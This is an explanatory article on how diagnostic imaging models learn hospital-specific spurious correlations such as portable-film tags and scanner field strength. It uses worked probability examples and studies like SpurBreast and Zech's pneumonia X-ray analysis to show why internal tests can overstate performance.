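# Spurious correlations and hospital-specific bias in diagnostic AI

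## How hospitals differ, and how a model can learn the differences

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's scans or records to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Much of it analyzes images, such as chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and microscope slides of tissue. Developers train a model on thousands of past cases labeled with their diagnoses, and the model learns patterns that go along with the diagnosis. Some of these patterns come from the illness, but others come from the hospital's machines, its practices and the kind of patients doctors send there. A model that relies on the hospital's patterns can do very well on that hospital's patients and badly on another's.

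Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace the problem of models failing at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Two decades later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnosis engine built from one site's data could work at others, because surveys had shown that the frequency and presentation of diseases vary widely from place to place.

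### Training and testing a model

A *learning algorithm* is the whole procedure that turns a training set of past cases into a *model*, the system that makes the predictions. The same algorithm gives a different model for each training set, so a fault in a model may lie in the algorithm or in the cases it received. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model $f$ until its average error over the $n$ training cases is as small as possible:

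$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a patient's image, $y_i$ the recorded diagnosis and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The sum does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of the hospital. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary training will favour a misleading feature if it is easier to learn than the real one.

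Developers test a model on patients whose data was not used to train it. In an *internal test*, these patients come from the hospital or hospitals that supplied the training data. For example, developers might train a model on 8,000 of a hospital's patients and test it on another 2,000. An *external test* uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, such as 2,000 people from the hospital across town. An internal test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training cases, but not that it has learned features specific to the hospital, because the test patients went through the same machines.

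*Prevalence* is the share of patients in a dataset who have the disease; if 50 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, it is 5%. *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.8 means the model ranks eight in ten such pairs correctly; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by diagnosis and hospital (or another feature). If a model is right about 95% of all patients but only 20% of the sick patients at one small hospital, its worst-group accuracy is 20%. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it minimizes average error, and a small group contributes little to that average.

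### What differs from one hospital to the next

Hospitals see different patients partly because of how those patients are selected. A specialist centre receives people whom another doctor already suspects of being ill, while a screening clinic sees mostly healthy people. Selection also happens within a hospital. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of dermatologists, who refer a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles does not represent moles in general. Referral can affect how far a disease has advanced by the time of the scan, too. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe places where patients have an ultrasound at different stages of the same illness because referral policies are inconsistent.

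Hospitals also use different scanners and imaging protocols. These affect resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image, according to *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models. Technicians often place a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and hospital software may later compress the file, rescale its greys or print text in a corner. Anything in the data that reveals which hospital, department or machine produced it is a *hospital signal*. Such signals can be very strong. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and for two of the three systems it was wrong on fewer than one X-ray in a thousand.

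When patients are too ill to travel to the X-ray room, a technician brings a portable machine to the bed, and the film is often marked PORTABLE. A blog post on the pneumonia work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows heatmaps of a model that estimates whether the heart is enlarged. On one bedside film, the model used the heart, but the word and the left-right marker also raised its estimate. On an ordinary film, the area around the marker lowered it. Heatmaps are crude, and these are a few hand-picked films, but the pattern makes sense because many bedside patients do have advanced heart disease.

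Hospitals also record diagnoses differently. One dataset takes its labels from laboratory tests, another from a radiologist's impression, and a third from software that reads the radiologist's report. Grading scales vary, and so does the experience of the people who apply them. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts labels from reports better in some languages than in others.

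These differences can mislead a model when the share of positive diagnoses also differs between scanners, wards or hospitals, whether because sicker people go to some of them or because someone there gives positive labels more readily. Contrast, greyscale, markers and printed text then all carry information about the diagnosis. If sick and healthy patients pass through every scanner in the same proportions, a scanner's contrast is harmless. Researchers can also create such a link when they assemble a dataset. Suppose they keep every sick patient, because the sick are scarce, but keep healthy patients only if the image is sharp. Blur is then associated with disease in the dataset, even though it wasn't at any hospital. Castro and colleagues describe this kind of selection as typical of curated benchmark datasets.

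### How the hospital enters the prediction

A hospital's location and referrals determine how common a disease is among its patients, and its equipment determines how their images look. The disease also affects the image, but only part of it, such as a white patch in the lung. The look a scanner gives an image has no direct causal link to the disease, but the two correlate because the hospital influences both.

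Jones and Glocker divide an image in this way, into a part caused by the disease and a part caused by the patient's group. They mean groups such as sex and race, but a hospital can take the same place in their diagram. They consider a dataset unbiased if the rest of the image gives no further information about the diagnosis once the disease-caused part is known. In *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, Shalit (2022) draws a similar graph that includes hospitals and notes that, in practice, nobody knows in advance which pixels belong to which part.

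For a single patient, Bayes' rule turns the picture into a sum:

$$\text{log-odds of disease} = \text{log-odds of disease at that hospital} + \log\frac{P(\text{findings}\mid\text{disease})}{P(\text{findings}\mid\text{no disease})}$$

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often these findings occur in people with the disease than in people without it. The formula assumes that the disease looks the same at every hospital, so only the first term depends on the hospital.

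Pneumonia might affect 30% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. If a patient has a shadow on the lung with a likelihood ratio of 4, the log-odds of pneumonia at A are −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54, a probability of 63%. At B they are −3.89 + 1.39 = −2.51, or 7.5%. Both probabilities are correct, so a model that can tell A's films from B's predicts better if it uses the difference in prevalence.

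Without the second term, the model ignores the lungs and ranks every patient from A above every patient from B. In a test set with equal numbers of patients from each hospital, 94% of the sick patients but only 42% of the healthy ones come from A, so the model's AUC is 0.76. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5 because it cannot distinguish between patients there.

The model's errors at a third hospital depend on that hospital's scanners. Suppose hospital C has B's prevalence and A's scanners. A model that uses both terms starts from A's log-odds and gives the patient with the shadow a 63% probability of disease, when the correct figure is 7.5%. If all of C's films look alike, the model adds the same excess to every patient's log-odds. The ranking of patients and the AUC within C stay the same, but the probabilities are wrong, which makes decisions based on a fixed cut-off unreliable. If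 C has both kinds of scanner and uses them on sick and healthy patients alike, the ranking also gets worse, because the scanner shifts a patient's log-odds by 3.0, as much as a finding 21 times more common in the sick than in the healthy.

All this requires that the image reveal its origin. Jones and Glocker write the prediction as a weighted sum, here with hospital $h$ in place of their patient group:

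$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{h}p(y\mid x,h)\,p(h\mid x)$$

When the image $x$ identifies the hospital, one weight $p(h\mid x)$ is close to 1 and the model can apply a separate rule to each hospital. Otherwise, it applies the same blend of rules to every patient. Researchers tested this idea on patient groups. Classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.64 from retinal photographs and 0.99 from one set of chest X-rays. The researchers then relabelled a random quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained disease models on the corrupted data and tested them on clean data. Where the group was hard to recognise (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, apparently because the other group's correct labels kept the shared rule from changing much. Where the group was easy to recognise, the model tended to become less accurate for the mislabelled group. Judging by the pneumonia study,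 hospitals are easy to recognise.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other, and they vary together by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) use the term in this sense in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, and prove that in regression models such correlations can improve performance on data like the training data. The example of A and B shows the same effect.

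Others use "spurious" to mean unstable. Ye and colleagues call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise distinguishes features whose relation to the label varies between environments from those whose relation stays fixed. By Shalit's formal definition, a model's internal representation of the patient contains spurious correlations if, given that representation, the diagnosis still depends on the hospital. The log-odds formula implies that even a model that uses only the lungs has spurious correlations by this definition whenever prevalence differs between hospitals. Shalit notes that leaving out patient demographics can cause the problem, just as using the scanner's pixels can.

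A third usage has more to do with purpose. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), since retitled *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers and analysed 65 closely. They found that machine-learning researchers rarely address causation directly. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not one a human would use, or does harm.

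The correlation between bedside X-rays and pneumonia is spurious in some senses but not others. It is non-causal, because the portable machine does not cause pneumonia. It is also stable, because doctors everywhere reserve the machine for the very ill. But it is of little use to a doctor who ordered the X-ray to find out about the lungs. Lasko and colleagues object to calling the use of such correlations cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why. They see no reason why a model that can infer this information should not use it. That is a fair defence of a model whose only job is to predict, but a weaker defence of one that advises a doctor who already knows the patient is in bed.

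A workable definition for hospital data combines the causal and stability senses of the term. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a diagnosis that holds in the data at hand but does not come from the disease, and so can vanish or reverse elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a rule a model has learned that relies on such a correlation. A dataset may contain a spurious correlation without every model trained on it learning the shortcut. Researchers cannot identify the dangerous correlations from statistics alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, concludes from a toy model of language that this takes knowledge of the domain, and Jones and Glocker make the corresponding point about medical images, where opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well.

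### Other reasons for a fall at a new hospital

A model that uses no shortcut can still score lower at a new hospital if the labels there are defined differently. Lasko and colleagues cite the sepsis model of Epic, a vendor of health-record software, whose performance fell at least partly because the new dataset used a more careful definition of sepsis. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports F1 scores (which combine the share of sick patients found with the share of alarms that are right) up to 0.19 lower on data from a children's hospital in Hainan than on a public dataset from Guangzhou, and concludes that the good results on public data were spurious. But the Hainan hospital also used a different diagnostic standard, combining tests for the pathogen with radiology and clinical signs, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from shortcuts and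 how much from the change in standard.

Hospitals also differ in how severe their cases are. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a group whose doctors diagnose a condition later, so that it looks worse on the film. A model trained on such patients will miss faint early shadows at other hospitals, even if it has used only the lungs in each image. A model's score can also rise at a new hospital that has more of the easy cases. Poorer image quality can hide a real finding even from a model that uses the right part of the image.

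*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that prevalence alone can change accuracy and F1 substantially. If a model correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones at every hospital, its accuracy is 85% and its F1 is 0.86 where half the patients are sick. Where 5% are sick, its accuracy is 80.5% and its F1 is 0.32, even though it performs the same within each group. AUC avoids this problem because it compares one sick patient with one healthy patient at a time, regardless of how many there are of each.

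A model's score may also drop at another hospital because its internal score was too high. The developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, first divided their data by image and not by patient, so films of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Lasko and colleagues add that the model still failed to transfer to other hospitals after the split was corrected, so an inflated internal score may not be the only explanation.

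In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) offer a way to narrow down what changed without new labels. Their procedure estimates the new hospital's prevalence, resamples the old data to match it and compares the images again. Any remaining difference suggests that the images have changed. The distinction matters because recalibrating a model for a new prevalence can make it worse if the scanner changed instead. On 250 mammography exams, comparing the model's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Detecting a change in the images doesn't show whether the model relied on what changed. Testing that requires cases in which the suspect feature varies and the disease does not.

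## Two hospitals with different data and the same misleading pattern: a worked example

Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, so when a model fails at a second hospital, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. The example below uses invented hospitals and patient data, so we can change a single feature and calculate the result.

Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of sick patients and 600 of healthy ones. The disease produces a sign in the lung, which a model finds in 80% of the sick patients and, mistakenly, in 20% of the healthy ones. Each hospital also has a bedside machine, which images 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy and leaves a mark on every film it takes. The mark is a text tag in the corner at A and an inverted greyscale at B, where bones look dark and air looks light. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the mark and the lung sign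 are independent, so a sick patient's film is equally likely to show the sign with or without the mark.

The text tag and the inverted picture each occur in 90% of films from sick patients and 10% of films from healthy patients. These are *analogous correlations*, which involve different visible features that relate to the disease in the same way. Because the features look nothing alike, someone comparing A's films with B's would find no shared feature to worry about.

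### Why the most accurate rule ignores the lung

For a patient at A, the log-odds of disease are a sum of three terms:

$$-0.41\;\pm\;2.20\;\pm\;1.39$$

The −0.41 is ln(400/600), the log-odds before anyone looks at the film. The 2.20 is ln(0.9/0.1), which counts as a plus if the film has the tag and as a minus if it doesn't. The 1.39 is ln(0.8/0.2) and works the same way for the lung sign. A's 1,000 films then fall into four kinds (the log-odds here come from unrounded terms):

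| Film at A | Log-odds | Probability of disease | Sick patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and lung sign | 3.18 | 96% | 288 | 12 |
| Tag, no lung sign | 0.41 | 60% | 72 | 48 |
| No tag, lung sign | −1.22 | 23% | 32 | 108 |
| Neither | −3.99 | 2% | 8 | 432 |

The most accurate rule classifies a patient as sick whenever the log-odds are above zero, so it classifies every patient whose film has a tag as sick and every other patient as healthy. The lung sign raises the probability that the patient is sick from 60% to 96% with a tag and from 2% to 23% without one, but it never changes the classification. To outweigh the tag, the lung sign would need log-odds of more than 1.79 (2.20 minus 0.41), and it has only 1.39.

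A rule that follows the tag is correct for 360 of the sick and 540 of the healthy, or 90% overall. A rule that uses only the lung is correct for 320 and 480, or 80%. Ordinary training minimises average error, so the model should learn to use the tag, and the developer will see a score of 90% on an internal test.

The same model scores very differently on other tests. No film at B has a text tag, so the model classifies everyone there as healthy and scores 60%, because 60% of the patients are healthy. In a balanced test set, half of the sick and half of the healthy have the tag, and the model correctly classifies 200 sick and 300 healthy patients, or 50%. In a reversed test set, 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy have the tag, and the model correctly classifies 40 sick and 60 healthy patients, or 10%. The rule that uses only the lung scores 80% on all four tests.

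The 60% accuracy at B overstates how well the model works, since the model finds none of the 400 sick patients there. AUC overstates it even more. The model's log-odds still rise when a film shows the lung sign, so it ranks B's patients by their lungs and gets an AUC of 0.80, exactly what a lung-only model would get. Its AUC is 0.95 at A, 0.65 on the balanced set and 0.15 on the reversed one. A developer who looked only at AUC would see a modest decline from A to B and would not learn that, at the usual cut-off, the model misses every sick patient at B.

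### Testing a model and testing an algorithm

These four tests show whether one model relies on the tag, but not whether the same learning algorithm would produce a better or worse model from other data.

Suppose the developer notices the tag and adds a step that crops printed text out of every image before training. With A's films, this algorithm produces a model that can use only the lung. The model scores 80% on new patients at A and on the balanced and reversed sets. It also scores 80% at B, assuming the lung sign is still readable on inverted films. The developer might understandably conclude that the algorithm filters out spurious correlations.

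If the developer now trains the same algorithm at B, there is no text to crop, so the inverted greyscale remains and the model learns to rely on it. The new model scores 90% on new patients at B, 60% at A, 50% on a balanced set and 10% on a reversed one, the same as with ordinary training. The algorithm only removes text, which worked at A because the spurious correlation there happened to be in the text. Testing the model from A on more patients, however carefully chosen, would not have revealed this, because that model was trained on images with the tags already cropped out.

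Developers test a model on new patients because it may have memorised the old ones. An algorithm can also fit its training hospital too closely, because its designers know what that hospital's films look like. Testing the filter on hospital B's analogous correlation is like testing a model on new patients, because the problem is the same but the developer didn't design for its details. To test an algorithm, developers therefore have to rerun it from the start on different training sets, each with its own mark, and run every test on each resulting model. A set of 10,000 X-rays from a single hospital counts as one training set.

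### Changing the training set

Training on both hospitals together achieves very little in this example. Suppose that films without a mark look the same at A and B. In the pooled data, a text tag is still nine times as common in the sick as in the healthy, and so is an inverted greyscale. The best rule classifies a patient as sick if the film has either mark. It scores 90% at both hospitals, so the drop from A to B disappears, but it still scores 50% on a balanced set. At hospital C, whose bedside machine leaves a different mark, such as a white border, the rule classifies everyone as healthy and scores 60%. However, the lung sign is equally informative at A and B, while each mark exists at only one of them. An algorithm trained on the pooled data could use this difference, and some methods do look for features that are stable across hospitals.

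Pooling can also make a partial filter look complete. If the text-cropping algorithm trains on A and B together, the best rule classifies a patient as sick if the greyscale is inverted or the lung shows the sign. The model scores 80% at A, 82% at B and 80% at C, as one would hope from a model that bases its diagnoses on the lungs. But its score at B drops to 60% if inverted films are equally common among B's sick and healthy patients, and to 38% if the correlation is reversed.

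The best rule also depends on the strength of the correlation. If the bedside machine images 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, the mark's log-odds are only 0.85, less than the lung sign's 1.39. The best rule then uses only the lung sign and scores 80% everywhere, even though the algorithm has no filter. With these numbers, this remains the best rule as long as the mark is on less than about 73% of the sick (and more than 27% of the healthy). Between 73% and 86%, the best rule requires both the mark and the lung sign to classify someone as sick. Above 86%, it uses only the mark.

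Real networks show a comparable pattern. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when stroke thickness was correlated with the answer. On a test set with the correlation reversed, methods for removing the shortcut did not substantially improve on ordinary training until the training correlation exceeded 85%. At 95%, most of them raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10. The constructed example has a threshold near 85% only by coincidence, but both have a range in which the correlation is present and does little harm.

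An external test can also miss the shortcut completely. If B's bedside machine prints the same text tag as A's, a model that relies on the tag scores 90% at both hospitals. This is a realistic worry because some marks, such as signs of medical treatment, appear on films everywhere.

The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The balanced and reversed sets use the mark from the training data. C has its own mark, which appears on 90% of its sick patients and 10% of its healthy ones.

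| Algorithm and training set | New patients at A | New patients at B | Balanced | Reversed | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ordinary training, B | 60 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ordinary training, A and B pooled | 90 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ordinary training, A, if B has the same tag | 90 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ordinary training, A, weaker mark (70% and 30%) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
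| Text cropping, A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Text cropping, B | 60 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The rows for the weaker mark and for text cropping at A are identical, although only one of the two algorithms has a filter. The grid shows text cropping both succeeding completely and failing completely.

### What a convincing result needs

Researchers run similar experiments on real X-rays by adding the mark themselves. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes a pneumonia dataset with a black dot, nine pixels in radius, in the centre of 90% of the films from sick patients and a few of those from healthy patients. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), each of five diagnoses had its own symbol. During training, about 81% of films carried the symbols for the patient's actual diagnoses, 9% carried the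 wrong ones and 10% carried none. The researchers then tested their models with the symbol on every positive case, with it on every negative case, and on the original films.

A mark added to films showing one condition can also affect a model's explanation for another. *Attri-Net* (2024) printed "CXR-ROOM1" only on films of patients with an enlarged heart. The text showed clearly in the model's visual explanation for an enlarged heart. It also showed faintly in the explanation for edema (a build-up of fluid), probably because the two conditions often occur together.

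With the weaker mark, ordinary training already scores 80% on every test, so an algorithm that filters nothing would score the same. To show that an algorithm filters out spurious correlations, the experiment needs a control in which ordinary training on the same data produces a model that relies on the mark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, make this a condition for a valid benchmark. They measured the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's accuracy across groups. It was 31.5 percentage points on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, but only 0.65 on ImageNetBG, a set of photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds, where the mitigation methods they compared all got similar scores.

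Models don't always learn the spurious cues in their training data, so a control is needed to check whether they have. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on data in which one attribute coincided perfectly with the diagnosis against models trained on unskewed datasets of similar size. All were tested on data without the correlation. When the attribute was the patient's sex, skewed training lowered AUC from 0.81 to 0.66 for heart failure at one hospital, and from 0.78 to 0.53 and 0.82 to 0.63 for pneumonia in two public datasets. When the attribute was a pacemaker, the skewed model did no worse, although only 9% of patients had one and the estimate was imprecise.

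The same researchers also blurred the images with one of two filters, depending on the diagnosis. They tried three pairs of filters, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. The diagnostic models did significantly worse with the first two pairs, but not with the third and subtlest. A corrective filter tested only on the subtlest blur would have seemed to work even though there was no significant drop in performance to correct.

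When a control fails, a good algorithm should still score about the same on ordinary, balanced and reversed test sets. The reversed set is needed to be sure. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert films, with sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of the training cases. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.79 on both the original and balanced test sets, but 0.46 on the reversed set, which is worse than chance. The first two scores probably agreed because the original test set lacked the strong correlation built into the training data, so it was already close to balanced. When Müller and Berens repeated the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training until all combinations were equally common, the AUCs were 0.88 on the original set, 0.88 on the balanced set and 0.84 on the reversed set.

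Similar accuracy across test sets is of little use if it is low on all of them. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to classify people as young or old from brain scans. In the training data, 90% of each age group came from one sex, and 90% from one of two source studies. Ordinary training gave 96.3% accuracy on data like the training data, 70.2% on a balanced set and 27.2% on a set with the associations reversed. A stripped-down version of the paper's method scored 46.3%, 53.5% and 54.0%, which is far more even but close to chance. The full version scored 84.2%, 82.6% and 82.8%, which is both even and well above chance. Its accuracy on data like the training data was 12 points lower than with ordinary training, but some loss there is to be expected. The lung-only rule in the constructed example loses 10 points.

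Finally, the result should hold for several kinds of mark, because success with one may be a poor guide to the next, just as the result of cropping out text at A is a poor guide to B. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds against land or water backgrounds, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. This may be partly because the benchmarks measure different things. The researchers estimate that spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but not of NICO++. Among benchmarks that pass their checks, method rankings tend to be more alike when spurious correlation contributes a similar degree of difficulty.

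Several marks can also occur in the same image. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) includes results on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object both usually correlate with the type of car. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on pictures like those in training. Its accuracy fell by 8 points when only the background conflicted with the car, by 10 when only the second object did, and by 61 when both did. A test that reverses only one mark can therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy.

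Removing one mark can leave a similar gap. If A's bedside machine printed a tag and also inverted the greyscale, a model would still score 90% at A after the tag was cropped out, by using the greyscale. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites Li and colleagues as showing that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others.

### SpurBreast: real scans with a built-in correlation

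*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) builds training and test sets of this kind from real breast MRI. The scans come from more than 900 patients at one university hospital, all with invasive breast cancer. An MRI scan is a stack of images called slices, about 250 per patient here, and the task is to identify the slices that contain a tumour. The dataset excludes slices at the border between those with a tumour and those without.

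They first set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for the test set and used slices with and without tumour from each of them. A patient's slices all come from the same scan, so scanner features can't predict which ones contain the tumour, and the test set is in effect balanced for those features. For training and validation, they split the remaining patients by some feature and took tumour slices only from one group and tumour-free slices only from the other. In one version, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla one. In another, the vertical orientation of the image matched the label. The validation set had the same correlation as the training set, so it works like an internal test.

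The researchers examined more than 100 features and reported on a handful. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on each version, and on three random splits without any built-in correlation:

| Feature that matched the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random splits) | 71–79% | 77–82% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
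| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

For field strength and orientation, the models' accuracy was about 100% in validation and about 50%, close to guessing, on the test set. Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different random patients and got similar results each time. They chose their final models by validation accuracy, as developers normally do, which here favors models that use the shortcut. Inspecting the images would not have revealed the field strength shortcut because, according to the researchers, scans from the two types of machine are visually indistinguishable.

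The orientation result resembles that of A's model at hospital B. The paper lists a positive predictive value of 0.04 and a negative predictive value of 1.00. But in every row of the results, accuracy is the simple average of these two values, which suggests that they are the shares of tumour and tumour-free slices that the network classified correctly. If so, the network classified almost every test slice as tumour-free, and was right about half of them for the same reason that A's model is right about 60% of B's patients.

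Ethnicity, menopause status and type of surgery matched the label just as completely, yet the models trained on those versions mostly still detected tumours. Some of their shortfall may have a cause other than shortcuts, since the ethnicity version had fewer training images (4,974) than any of the random splits. The constructed example also assumes that a model reads the mark without error, and how reliably it does so matters here. If a mark matches the diagnosis perfectly but the model reads it correctly only 70% of the time, its log-odds are again 0.85, and the appearance of the lung determines the prediction. Field strength affects the whole image and a network apparently detects it with ease, whereas a patient's ethnicity is presumably much harder to see in a slice of breast tissue.

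A blog post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports something similar for text. A language model trained to separate Spanish computer code from English prose learned to separate Spanish from English. In 1,326 tests, each pairing two of 37 features, a single strength score for each feature predicted which one a fine-tuned model would follow in 92% of pairs. For a few pairs, the feature the model learned depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The author relied heavily on AI to run the experiments and puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. If medical images behave the same way, it would be worth training on data from a hospital where the mark appears with health as well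 as from one where it appears with disease.

SpurBreast provides the control condition for a test of filtering algorithms. Its two strong marks, image orientation and field strength, differ in the same way as the tag and the inverted greyscale. Randomly flipping training images, a common step in training, should remove the orientation signal and bring the test score back towards the 77–82% of the random splits. Flipping should have almost no effect on the score for the field-strength version.

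## Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues found a spurious correlation in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Unlike the correlations in SpurBreast, it had not been created on purpose. When they published their study in *PLOS Medicine* in 2018, they knew of no earlier work that had tested whether neural networks for radiology still perform well on another hospital's images.

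The three hospital systems supplied 158,323 frontal X-rays. The largest set, 112,120 images, came from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research hospital in Maryland, and 1.2% of these images were labeled with pneumonia. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396 images, 34.2% of them with pneumonia. The Indiana University Network for Patient Care supplied 3,807 images, of which only 39 (1.0%) had pneumonia.

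The researchers rebuilt CheXNet and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They set aside 20% of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai for testing, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. They used all of the Indiana images as an external test set.

### Five comparisons

The three models allow five comparisons between an internal and an external test. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model performed equally well on both tests.

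| Training data | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | <0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.273 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

Three of the five drops are significant, but they don't all mean the same thing, because some hospitals' images are harder to read. Comparing two models on the same patients helps account for this. On NIH's patients, Mount Sinai's model scored 0.717 and NIH's own model scored 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals. So more than half of the Mount Sinai model's drop from 0.802 may be because NIH's images are harder to read or its labels less reliable. The gap is wider on Mount Sinai's patients, where NIH's model scored 0.695 and Mount Sinai's own model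 scored 0.802, but Mount Sinai's model was trained on about ten times as many positive cases.

The two nonsignificant drops are weak evidence that the models transfer well. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807. The true AUC could be about 0.1 lower than at NIH.

The joint model's score fell the most, from 0.931 to 0.815, but 0.815 was still the highest of the three models' scores at Indiana. Judging by these figures, Indiana's doctors would have done no worse with the joint model than with either of the others, so the score that needs explaining is the 0.931.

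### Why the pooled score was so high

Training on both hospitals hardly changed how well the model ranked patients within either one. The joint model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test patients, compared with 0.802 for the model trained on Mount Sinai alone. On NIH's patients it was 0.733, slightly below the NIH model's 0.750. The joint model's AUC reached 0.931 only when the researchers combined the two test sets.

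After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a deliberately trivial model that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test set.

In a pooled test set, the sick and the healthy patient in a pair often come from different hospitals. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits the AUC for two groups of patients accordingly. With hospitals as the groups, the formula is

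$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{i,j}s_i\,h_j\,A_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the sick patients who come from hospital $i$, $h_j$ is the share of the healthy patients who come from hospital $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the probability that the model ranks a sick patient from $i$ above a healthy one from $j$.

The study's accuracy figures imply that the test sets contained about 2,995 positive images from Mount Sinai and 263 from NIH. We can use these numbers to calculate how common each kind of pair is. For the last column, we assume that the joint model, too, ranks everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from NIH.

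| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | 100% | 100% (assumed) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0% | 0% (assumed) |
| **All pairs** | | 100% | **86.1%** | **93.1%** |

Both totals match the published AUCs. This doesn't prove the assumption, because a few errors in the first row could cancel out a few successes in the fourth. But the fourth row is so small that the joint model must have ranked at least about 98% of the first-row pairs correctly.

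Some of that success could be legitimate. Many of Mount Sinai's sick patients may look much sicker than NIH's healthy ones, in which case a model that used only the lungs would rank most of these pairs correctly. The single-hospital models help estimate how many, because neither could have learned that pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at the other. When Zech and colleagues tested them on the pooled set, the NIH model scored 0.773 and the Mount Sinai model 0.862. By the same arithmetic, they ranked roughly 80% and 90% of the pairs in the first row correctly. Joint training raised this to 98% without improving the ranking within either hospital, which suggests that the model had learned to tell the hospitals apart and use the difference in prevalence.

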